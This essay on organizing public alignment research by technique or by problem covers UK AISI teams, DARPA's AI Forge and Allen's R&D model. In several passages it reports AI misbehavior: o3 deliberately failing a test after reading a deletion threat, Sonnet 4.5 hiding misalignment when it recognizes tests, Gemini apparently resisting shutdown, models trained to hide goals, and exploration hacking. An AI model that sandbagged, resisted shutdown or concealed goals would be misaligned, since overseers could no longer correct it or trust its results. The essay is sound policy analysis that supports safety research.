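# Organizing public alignment research centers by technique or by problem

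## Two ways to divide alignment research between centers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is a separate field because developers build modern models by training neural networks on huge amounts of data and feedback, rather than writing their behavior line by line. A network that does well in training can still act in unwanted ways in a new setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points out that scientists still largely do not understand what goals, if any, current models have. Most work in the field therefore aims more narrowly to get AI to behave as intended.

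Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment": a system that reliably does the task its user sets, a system whose deployment does not worsen social ills, and a future system that does not pursue its own goals against human interests. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps its users and limits misinformation, but a researcher worried about an AI takeover may object that it also makes a badly motivated system more competent.

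A government that funds research centers has to give each one a remit, a written statement of what the center is responsible for and how the government will judge it. A *technique center* is responsible for a method or body of expertise, which it applies to whatever problems the method or expertise suits. A *problem center* is responsible for answering a question or fixing a failure, using whatever methods work.

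### The grid

The difference is easiest to see in a table with techniques as rows and problems as columns. Four techniques serve as examples. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and how that produces the model's behavior. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes debate alongside weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model with the aim that the model will outperform the supervisor. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how training shapes what a model learns. Adversarial testing means attacking a model with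 inputs or situations designed to make it fail.

The columns are three problems. The first is hidden goals, which are aims or tendencies that a model does not disclose when asked about them. The second is models that behave differently when tested, which evaluators already face. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note threatening high-scoring models with deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. The third is oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, where no person can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

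| | Hidden goals | Models that behave differently when tested | Oversight of systems more capable than their overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Search a model's internal activity for traces of the goal | Suppress the internal signal for "this is a test" and rerun the test | Check what a model represents internally when people cannot judge its answers |
| **Scalable oversight** | Reward one model for exposing another's deception | Review proposed actions in live use as well as in training | Debate, splitting tasks into parts, weak-to-strong generalization |
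| **Learning theory** | Find a statistic that signals a concealed objective | Predict which training choices yield good conduct only in training | Prove when debate training settles on honest answers |
| **Adversarial testing** | Prompt the model in many unusual ways until the goal surfaces | Design tests that still work when the model recognizes them | Look for errors in the oversight method that a model could exploit |

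A technique center applies one technique to many problems, while a problem center applies many techniques to one problem. *Learning Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, is organized almost purely by technique. It applies one body of mathematics to training dynamics, deception, oversight and worst-case failures.

The problem of hidden goals is an example of a column. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 concealed behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them further not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model with one of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses at the behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, without examining the tested model's internals,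 and reached 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one class of easier models, but one of them, which steers a model's internal activity toward honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

A problem center would want to run this comparison from the start. An interpretability center has less reason to, since it might show that someone else's methods work better. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools surfaced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. Working out why and repairing the tool takes patience, and a center judged only on catching hidden goals could reasonably drop that work in favor of whatever already scores 58%. The experiment covers one investigator and artificially implanted behaviors, so the ranking of tools may not last.

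Teams also move between the two arrangements. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and began choosing problems first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with a case from Anthropic, another AI developer. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behavior, largely because it recognized the tests. When researchers found the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team still has the specialists a technique center would hire, but it now chooses methods as a problem center would. It looks for problems where its expertise should give it an edge, then tries the simplest method first, whether or not that method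 is interpretability. When Google's Gemini model appeared to resist being shut down, the team read the model's written reasoning, saw that the instructions had confused it, and clarified them without investigating further.

### Where the distinction blurs

Adversarial robustness can be treated as a problem or as a technique. As a problem, it means keeping a model behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Casper and Mindermann present it this way, citing a competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial systems. As a technique, it means adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it on the results. In the same agenda, they call this a standard but flawed defense. A center whose remit is "adversarial robustness" could therefore be organized by either problem or technique.

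One way to classify a center's remit is to ask what happens if a different method solves the problem. Casper and Mindermann report such a case for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Researchers found that filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than methods applied after training did. A center responsible for protecting models from tampering could adopt data filtering and report success, whereas a center responsible for adversarial training would have a reason to shrink.

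Whether a research area counts as a technique or a problem can also depend on the level at which one looks. The grid above lists scalable oversight as a technique, but it began as one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that agenda with turning philosophical worries into technical research. UK AISI still defines scalable oversight as a problem, with debate and task decomposition as methods for solving it. Oversight is the problem for someone designing debates, but one of several tools for someone trying to catch a deceptive model. Interpretability can also be seen both ways. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) separate problems in the field's own methods and foundations from problems in applying them, for example to monitoring.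 A center responsible for interpretability could spend a decade on the foundations and still be working within its assigned technique.

The categories also change over time. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is an annual survey that sorts the field's work into about 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology*, the work in an agenda may be grouped by similar methods, similar aims, or simply the people involved. In 2025 the editors replaced their top-level division, "control" versus "understanding", with "black-box" versus "white-box", which divides work by method instead of purpose. A center with buildings, staff and a ten-year remit cannot reorganize every year as a survey can.

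Funders can also divide research by academic discipline. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad challenges for a public alignment fund: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, and designing systems that do not attempt them. It then arranges the research as questions for particular disciplines. The stated reason is recruitment, since a mathematician or an economist can go straight to the part that needs them. The drawback is that the same problem can end up under several disciplines. Scalable oversight appears under learning theory and again in UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, and someone has to notice when two grantees in different departments are working on the same thing. Organizations can also deliberately combine two ways of dividing research through a matrix structure, in which researchers belong to a specialist group and also answer to a project.

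### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Three outcomes matter most in choosing between rows and columns. A good division would encourage one of them and avoid the other two.

Foundational progress means results or tools that later work in several areas depends on. A long list of publications does not amount to it, and neither does one finished product. Economists have tried to measure something similar with patents. Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1997), in *University Versus Corporate Patents*, used later citations to gauge how basic an invention was, and Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*, published indices of this kind for US patents. Their "generality" index looks at how widely citations spread across fields. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of an invention's citations that come from each field, then

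generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …).

An invention's generality score is 0 if only one field cites it and 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75 if four fields cite it equally. Hall and Trajtenberg used generality and related measures to search three million patents for general-purpose technologies, and the top of the list was mostly information technology, including object-oriented software. That result is encouraging, but the measures have had little validation. Trajtenberg and colleagues tested theirs against a prior belief that universities do more basic research than companies. An earlier version of their paper, *Ivory Tower Versus Corporate Lab*, reported that many of the measures fitted that belief. Nobody has a comparable prior belief about technique and problem centers to test the measures against.

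A worse difficulty for alignment is that the score depends on how the evaluator defines a field. Suppose 40 later papers cite a new interpretability tool, all of them by interpretability researchers, with ten papers on each of four problems. The tool scores 0 if the papers are sorted by technique and 0.75 if they are sorted by problem. A test set for hidden goals that researchers from four techniques cite equally would score 0.75 by technique and 0 by problem. A technique center's best work tends to spread across problems, while a problem center's tends to spread across techniques, so an evaluator could decide which center scores higher by choosing the classification. Reporting both scores is the minimum, but even then, citations arrive late and miss tools that people use without citing.

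Expert review can catch some of what citations miss, but reviewers also bring their own views of what the field is for. Jha and colleagues propose separate reviewer pools for the different meanings of alignment. This is a sensible way to judge whether a paper succeeds on its own terms, but it gives a funder no common scale for comparing papers across pools. Reviewers who specialize in a technique may also have the most to lose if it declines.

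Duplication occurs when two groups do work so similar that the second adds little information. Replication and rival approaches do not count, because a second attempt can be informative precisely when it resembles the first. The obvious measure of duplication is overlap between projects. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) measures this crudely, using the editors' best guesses at which of 13 problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. It lists 29 agendas under goals that generalize badly to new situations, 26 under systems that can fool human supervisors, and none under plans too complex for people to understand. The counts for all 13 problems add up to 128, or nearly two problems for each of the roughly 70 agendas, so funding by problem would leave many agendas eligible under more than one.

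Those numbers show crowding, which may or may not be waste. In AuditBench, for example, the investigator had a slightly lower overall success rate with Petri, an automated auditing tool, than with plain chat (30.9% against 35.5%). But with Petri's transcripts it caught models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone, though it did worse on other behaviors. Petri looks redundant if judged by topic and average score, but dropping it would lose information.

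Overlap counts can also err in the opposite direction, when work under different names shares the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might cause them to fail. Three methods that fit easily into current training practice, including weak-to-strong generalization, shared almost all their failure conditions. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide. The comparison rests on the two researchers' judgment and is rough in places. For example, their table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while their text allows for both. Still, a funder with a center for each method could have much less variety in its research than the number of centers implies.

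Lock-in is continued investment in an approach because of past investment, after its prospects have fallen below those of the alternatives. A natural measure is how long a center takes to stop a failing line of work, but it is hard to decide when the failure began. Nanda, Engels and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. The team tracked how accurately the components reproduced that activity, and the accuracy improved, but the tool gave mostly poor results on practical tasks. The team cut the work back, though it still considers the tool useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. The failure could be dated from the first bad practical result, or from months earlier, when someone could have run the practical test and did not. The earlier date makes the delay longer and is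 much harder to establish.

A short time to stop is not always a good sign, either, because a center that abandoned everything early would score very well. The DeepMind team now aims for a clear signal on a new direction within two weeks. A commenter on its post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and the team concedes that strict time limits may sacrifice breakthroughs.

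### Why the evidence is indirect

Better measures would not settle which structure works better, because funders do not assign structures at random, and strong groups tend to win competitions. In the first round of its Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 based partly on team capability, and funded 60 after expert review. If those 60 outperform the rejected applicants, some of the difference will be because they were stronger to begin with. Competitions for whole centers also favor strong groups.

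Even the direction of the bias is unclear when comparing technique centers with problem centers. A mature method backed by famous laboratories will attract good proposals for a technique center. A frightening new failure may lead to a problem center with more money, more political attention and a harder task. Comparing the two centers' results would not separate the effect of the remit from the effects of the people, the budget and the difficulty of the work.

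Most evaluations measure a program against its own goals instead of comparing the two structures. A technique center promises tools and trained specialists, while a problem center promises progress on its problem, so each can meet its goals without anyone learning whether the other structure would have done more with the same money. AuditBench compares rival tools on a common test, but it does not compare the organizations that might build them.

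Comparing one team's work before and after a change of remit removes some of these differences, since the people stay largely the same, but it adds another because the field changes too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite rapid progress in AI as one reason for changing course, along with what they had learned about their own methods. If their output improves, part of the improvement will come from having better models to study, and there is no matching team that kept the old remit to compare them with.

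## How governments divide alignment research now

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assigns most of its teams a problem to work on. Its Alignment Team breaks one of those problems into the steps of an argument, while AISI's fund for outside researchers sorts similar work by academic discipline. The United States started in 2026 with headings that look like techniques, and within months it had begun to list problems under them.

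### Teams at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) divides the institute's research into risks and solutions. Six risk areas each cover a kind of harm: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two more groups support the rest. Science of Evaluations checks whether the institute's tests and statistics are sound, and Capabilities Post-Training tries to get the best possible performance out of a model so that tests do not understate what it can do. Of the three solutions teams, Safeguard Analysis works on defenses against people who attack or misuse models, Control works on limiting the harm an untrusted model could do, and Alignment works on building models that do not attempt harm. AISI calls the agenda a snapshot, so the list may have changed.

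Each team's entry opens with a problem statement, and most of the teams are organized by problem. One concern of the Autonomous Systems team is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. As one would expect of a problem center, the team plans to try several techniques: reading the model's written reasoning, detecting lies without examining the model's internals, and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The team considers it essential to compare these techniques because each may work better in different situations.

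The two measurement groups are closer to rows, and they overlap with the columns. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model hid it. Capabilities Post-Training handles failures to draw out an ability and Autonomous Systems handles hidden abilities, but the score alone doesn't show which team should investigate.

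The division between work on risks and work on solutions is also loose. The Cyber Misuse team studies how developers could reduce the risks it finds, and Safeguard Analysis works with the risk teams to identify likely routes of attack. A team can therefore start on a fix as soon as it finds a failure, without first handing the failure to someone else, but two teams can reasonably believe they are responsible for the same fix.

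### Turning a safety case into subproblems

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI's Alignment Team sketches such arguments before the evidence exists to find the steps that have no support.

The team begins with the claim that a system is honest, because an honest system could tell its overseers whether a plan would cause harm, and a dishonest one could conceal anything else that was wrong with it. The team then picks a training method, initially debate, and asks what would have to be true for that method to produce an honest system. Part of the answer is a proof that the system will have some property if training converges, meaning that it settles on a strategy that further training would not improve. The team calls this an asymptotic guarantee. It needs separate evidence that training will converge, since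 the proof does not show this.

Writing the argument out exposes several gaps, including the problem of obfuscated arguments. Debate relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a dishonest debater can sometimes produce, in polynomial time, an argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Suppose, for example, that building an n-step argument takes n² operations and finding its flaw takes 2ⁿ. With 50 steps, the dishonest side needs 2,500 operations and the honest side about a million billion. Complexity theorists don't need to know much about AI to look for debate rules that would keep the honest side's work manageable. AISI is optimistic about finding such rules, though it expects that the first solutions may depend on strict assumptions.

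Another gap is that human judges tend to share the same mistakes, so asking more judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were random. A more cautious approach is to assume that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, then check whether an unlucky choice of those questions would reverse the outcome of the debate. If it would, the procedure should return "uncertain" instead of a verdict.

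Even successful training leaves some errors. A guarantee that a model is honest at least 99.9% of the time allows a thousand dishonest answers in every million. If these were scattered at random, most would do little damage, but a capable model that could choose when to be dishonest might save them for the questions that matter most. AISI therefore wants ways to find "bad contexts", the situations that cause an otherwise well-behaved model to act maliciously. Stating this as a separate subproblem gives interpretability researchers a target that doesn't require understanding the whole network, and lets oversight researchers do their own part on the assumption that someone else will solve it.

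On the grid, the Alignment Team is responsible for the honesty column and assigns individual cells to specialists. This is an attractive compromise between organizing by technique and by problem, but it has two weaknesses. First, the list of subproblems depends on the method the team sketched. Obfuscated arguments matter mainly for debate and similar methods, whereas bad contexts would matter under almost any training method, so work on bad contexts would remain useful if debate failed. Second, a safety case needs every step of its argument, so a funder that filled four of five gaps would still lack a safety case, even if all four papers were good. The team thinks safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees are still far off.

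### One subproblem on its way to a grant

A proof about debate training that assumes the training fully converges would not apply to a model that explored too little. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives rewards for good ones, so it cannot learn to prefer an action it never tries. A model may explore too little by accident, or a capable model might avoid certain actions on purpose so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. AISI hopes that learning theory and interpretability will both help with this problem, and its Autonomous Systems team separately plans to test whether models are capable of exploration hacking.

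Outside researchers reach the subproblem a different way, through the call for proposals of the Alignment Project, the international fund that AISI launched in July 2025. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science and benchmark design among the priorities. AISI orders the disciplines roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. A learning theorist can find a question about training dynamics in the call without reading the argument for debate, but might then prove something under assumptions that make the result unusable in the safety case.

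AISI has two chances to catch this. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its staff worked with the shortlisted teams on their plans, budgets and theories of how the work would help before the final review. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers grantees an expert researcher from the Alignment Team to discuss ideas with throughout the project. These conversations matter more in a funding call arranged by discipline than in a problem center, where the people proving theorems and the people using them would already be assigned the same problem.

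Of the three awards that AISI describes in detail, the one closest to the convergence subproblem went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Today's optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal settings during training, can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up convergence and whether developers could use the predictability to steer training toward aligned solutions that are more complex than the misaligned ones.

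That is relevant to the missing step but would not supply it alone. In debate training, whether a move is good depends on how the opponent plays, and the opponent is learning too. Predicting where one model's training will end up therefore does not show that two debaters will settle on honesty. AISI presents the grant as work on predictable training in general and does not tie it to the debate safety case, so someone will still have to connect the two.

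The other two awards relate to the safety case differently. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. This is a competing way to get trustworthy answers, and it might work even if debate fails. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Their project brings a new discipline into the field, which was the purpose of the arrangement by discipline. Supporting much more than the gaps in one argument protects the fund if it chose the wrong argument, but it also makes the results of the 60 projects harder to combine.

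Applications for the funding came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about one in 13 succeeded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports successful projects in eight countries. The field is small enough that advisers and grantees overlap. AISI lists Bengio among the experts who guide the fund's direction, although expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

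The fund grew from over £15 million to £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million, or about a fifth. The average is roughly £450,000 a project, with individual grants between £50,000 and £1 million. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it expected to open a second round that summer. It has since closed applications and now thinks a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. Safety case sketches may keep leading to new subproblems, but a researcher who sees how to fill one of the gaps today has no open Alignment Project call to apply to.

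AISI has also funded research by problem. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on four AI security challenges. AISI's *Grants* sets out a quick process: two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks for applicants to complete a full application with an AISI research sponsor, and a decision within another four weeks. The institute then pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports. This payment arrangement suits work with visible intermediate results better than an attempt to prove a theorem, which might take two years or never succeed.

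### AI Forge

The American program, AI Forge, began with a sentence in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for work on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, developed the program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of university research. The two agencies work with the standards center then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

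Officials and companies then chose research challenges for the three headings, or "thrusts". In January 2026 a workshop brought together eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed, lists five challenges for each thrust. DARPA argues that they deserve public money because they lack an immediate commercial payoff and companies neglect them. The companies that helped choose the challenges are well placed to know what they neglect, but they also have an interest in getting the government to pay for research they would otherwise have to fund themselves.

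DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making AI systems' behavior, decisions and impacts understandable to people, so its five challenges do not all fit neatly into the interpretability row of the grid. Three resemble the work of a technique center. They call for methods that identify the causes of a model's behavior and not just correlations, automated explanations that remain accurate, and ways to trace an AI agent's planning, tool use and memory. The other two fit less well. One is to find the root cause of failures that emerge only after long interactions, without access to the model's internals. The other is to evaluate scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts, which on the grid is an oversight problem.

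The adversarial robustness thrust covers poisoned training data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents in which an attacker has subverted some members, and systems that keep learning after deployment. The remaining thrust, control, covers keeping AI systems within what their operators intend. In the first cycle, the fifth challenge in each of the three thrusts was about evaluation.

In its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (June 1, 2026), DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months. The first revision, described in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* on the program's contractor-run site, cuts the challenges from fifteen to nine and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance. The new thrust includes verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise, previously under interpretability, and maintaining the case for trusting a system as conditions change.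 Interpretability now has two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". A team could meet the first with a statistical monitor, without examining the model's internals. The thrust is therefore still named for a technique, but its work is now defined by a problem. DARPA's program page still shows the original three thrusts.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how a challenge becomes a project. A university joins a forum run by the nonprofit Riverside Research, then submits an abstract of up to five pages. A governing council picks some teams for a pitch day and selects winners from them, and Riverside Research negotiates the contracts. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, with computing provided separately, and teams are expected to release their results under permissive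 open-source licenses.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, and it must address one challenge in one thrust. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them or persuade them to write a joint proposal under one challenge. Researchers can still join any number of proposals led by other universities, so it may be easier to combine techniques across universities than within one.

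The timetable is also a problem, because a 12-month project will usually outlast the list of challenges it answered, and may outlast two. Automated interpretability had its own challenge in the first cycle but has no heading in the second, so a team funded to work on it could finish on time and find that the council's priorities have changed. Frequent revision keeps the program from being locked into old priorities, and DARPA has long run projects with fixed end dates, but a new research tool can easily need more than a year before anyone else depends on it.

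No results are available for judging AI Forge. Nearly 130 institutions responded to DARPA's request for information in June 2026, and the first cycle has closed. But GovSignals' page lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, though this version of the page still describes three thrusts. DARPA's program page lists no funded projects. The British fund is ahead of AI Forge in this respect.

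### Other public bodies

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has a different remit from AI Forge. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models for vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behavior. CAISSI is therefore organized by problem, but the problems mostly concern what people might do with AI. The risk from a model that conceals its own goals is harder to demonstrate, so under this remit it would probably get lower priority than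 the risk from a model that can help write malware.

The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, back the Alignment Project, a British fund. Joining it saves them the cost of designing a call and reviewing hundreds of applications, and reduces the chance that several governments fund the same research without knowing it. But their contributions also follow Britain's classification of alignment research, so none of them will fund a question that the British call leaves out unless an applicant proposes it unprompted.

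### Problems with two owners and problems with none

The table sets the British and American remits against the three problems from the grid and two others that appear in them.

| Problem | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | Autonomous Systems tests for harmful tendencies; Alignment works on honesty | No challenge of its own; "Predict Emerging Failure" is the nearest |
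| Models that behave differently when tested | Autonomous Systems, through its work on sandbagging | Part of one first-cycle challenge on evaluation; no heading in the second cycle |
| Oversight of systems more capable than their overseers | Alignment Team and Alignment Project | AI assurance, for scientific results |
| Attacks on AI systems | Safeguard Analysis | Adversarial robustness |
| Harm from many agents interacting | Societal Resilience, for effects on markets and communications | First-cycle challenge on subverted agents; no heading in the second cycle |

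Both Britain and the United States have a public program working on oversight, but there is little sign of duplication yet. The British team wants a guarantee that training produces honest systems. The American challenge, as DARPA first described it, is to produce a traceable package of evidence for a particular scientific result. Such packages would be useful if no guarantee is ever found, and less necessary if one is. The two countries' work on attacks overlaps more. Safeguard Analysis plans to develop better ways to detect and mitigate poisoned training data, and the first AI Forge list included a nearly identical challenge. But AI Forge funds only American universities and military academies and aims at military uses, so a second attempt might reveal different weaknesses.

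The clearest gap in the American program is research on hidden goals. The first AI Forge report mentioned testing for deception and drifting goals, but only as one component of an evaluation challenge. A university could do excellent work for the program on explaining failures or surviving attacks without ever establishing whether a model was pursuing an undisclosed goal. In Britain, two teams each handle part of this problem. Autonomous Systems looks for bad tendencies in existing models, and Alignment tries to train future ones to be honest. Each team could fairly say it had done its job even if a model passed every test for bad tendencies and was later caught lying.

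Risks from groups of agents are covered less well. Societal Resilience plans to model how interacting agents could destabilize markets or communications, and AI Forge's first list covered agents that an attacker had turned against their group. Neither remit clearly covers agents that nobody has attacked and that behave acceptably alone but cause harm together.

The United States and the UK have opposite problems with interpretability. The United States has a research thrust for it, but the thrust's challenges increasingly concern other topics. The UK's AISI has no interpretability team in its agenda, although its Autonomous Systems and Control teams both plan to use probes and its Alignment Team wants interpretability researchers to work on bad contexts. All three teams have reasons to use interpretability tools, but none is responsible for improving them when they fail for reasons unrelated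 to its own problem.

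## Keeping specialists current and coordinating their work

At Britain's AI Security Institute, someone who trains probes for the Control team works alongside the people who need them. That helps the project, but without an interpretability team, the specialist has fewer colleagues who might tell them about a better kind of probe. Staff at a national interpretability center would hear about new methods quickly but might learn too late that an audit needed something else. Thomas Allen, who studied engineers' communication at MIT from the 1960s onward, built a model for deciding which problem is worse.

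### Allen's model

*Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity* (Allen, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of technical conversation. Engineers use one to pass on results that other engineers need for their part of the job, and the other to keep up with their specialty, which may not affect this month's work but affects the quality of their work in the long run. A laboratory can make either kind easier by choosing who sits together and who reports to whom. A functional organization groups people by specialty, as universities have long done, while a project organization moves them out of their departments to work under one project manager.

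Allen gives colleagues a lot of weight because engineers seemed to learn more from them than from reading. Some of the evidence comes from unusual cases in which government agencies gave parallel contracts to competing companies, so the results were directly comparable. Marquis (1965), in *Annual Report Research Program on the Management of Science and Technology 1964-1965*, describes early MIT findings that the better groups in these cases relied more on sources inside their own laboratories. In 22 competitions for Air Force and NASA contracts, the time a team spent on the literature had no correlation with the quality of its proposal. This doesn't prove that conversation causes good work, since a laboratory full of able people also has more colleagues worth asking.

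Functional departments tend to work on whatever part of a problem suits them. *The Matrix Organization* repeats an old aerospace joke that engineers expect every problem to have an engineering solution. Project teams coordinate well, but their members tend to lose touch with their specialties, and eventually the whole organization does too. Allen says this happened to a number of aerospace and electronics companies in the 1960s and 1970s.

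How much a person loses by joining a project team depends on how fast knowledge in the specialty changes, which Allen writes as dK/dt, and how long the assignment lasts, T. On a graph with T on the horizontal axis and dK/dt on the vertical axis, the boundary between joining the team and staying in the department is a line that slopes down from left to right. Below the line are short assignments and slow-moving specialties, where people have little to miss and should join the project team. Above it are long assignments in fast-moving specialties, where people would fall behind if they joined, so they should stay in their departments and work for the project from there.

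The position of the line depends on how much the parts of the project rely on each other, which Allen calls subsystem interdependence, or Iss. If one person's work keeps changing what another should do next, coordination matters more, so the line moves up and to the right and more people belong in the team. If the parts barely affect each other, the line moves toward the lower left corner and most people can stay where they are. The model applies to each person separately, so a project can have some specialists in the team and others in their home departments.

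Allen says companies usually do the reverse, though he gives no figures. They consider only how long the project will last, leaving engineers in their departments if it will take six months or a year and forming a team if it will take several years. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Basic Tradeoff and Dilemma in Product Development Organization*, a set of course slides on the model, adds that companies ignore the speed of technical change even though they can often measure it. Most also ignore interdependence, though seasoned project managers do consider it.

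*Organizing for Product Development* (Allen, 2001) uses four parameters. The new one is the rate at which the market changes (dM/dt in the MIT slides). A fast-changing market favors project teams because departments respond to it more slowly. A public research center has no customers in this sense, but the nearest equivalent to market change is the regular arrival of new AI models with new failures to study. The same models also make interpretability methods go out of date, so the two rates rise together, one favoring project teams and the other favoring departments. The rates diverge only for some kinds of work. An audit has to follow the latest model, while a proof about debate training addresses much the same question from year to year.

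### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and are not Allen's. Suppose that a share r of a specialty turns over each year as new methods replace old ones, and that a researcher who joins a project team learns none of the new methods. After t years the researcher is out of date on a share rt of the field. Over an assignment of T years that share climbs steadily from 0 to rT, so on average

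staleness = rT/2.

Suppose also that sitting with the team brings a coordination gain of 0.4, just enough to offset being 40% out of date. If half the specialty turns over each year (r = 0.5), a researcher on a nine-month assignment is out of date by an average of 0.5 × 0.75 / 2 = 0.19. This is less than 0.4, so the researcher should join the problem team. For a three-year assignment, the average is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, which favors the specialist group. This figure is too high, because the whole specialty has turned over after two years and nobody can be more than 100% out of date. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.67, which still favors the specialist group.

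The two arrangements break even when the staleness equals the coordination gain, which happens at T = 2 × gain / r. With the numbers above, T is 1.6 years. The table lists the break-even point for other cases.

| Share of the specialty that turns over each year | Loosely connected work (gain of 0.2) | Closely connected work (gain of 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 25% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
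| 50% | just under 10 months | 1.6 years |

Nobody has measured r for interpretability in this sense, so 50% is a guess, though a plausible one given how soon Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

An interpretability researcher who joins a nine-month audit of a new model for hidden goals should move to the audit team, because questioning the model and examining its internals are closely connected. A suspicious answer suggests where to look inside the model, and an odd internal signal suggests what to ask next. A specialist working alongside the auditors might also catch the kind of evidence that the AuditBench investigator had but failed to use.

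Suppose the same researcher spends three years helping theorists work out when debate training leads to honest answers. The researcher and the theorists may need to compare results only once a month, so the coordination gain might be 0.2. That is less than the staleness of 0.67, so the researcher should stay with other interpretability specialists. A mathematician on the same project whose tools turn over at 5% a year would lose only 0.05 × 3 / 2 ≈ 0.08 to staleness, and could sit with the project team for all three years.

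For this purpose, T has to include all the time a researcher spends away from the specialist group. Four nine-month audits in a row amount to a three-year assignment unless the researcher returns to the group and catches up between audits.

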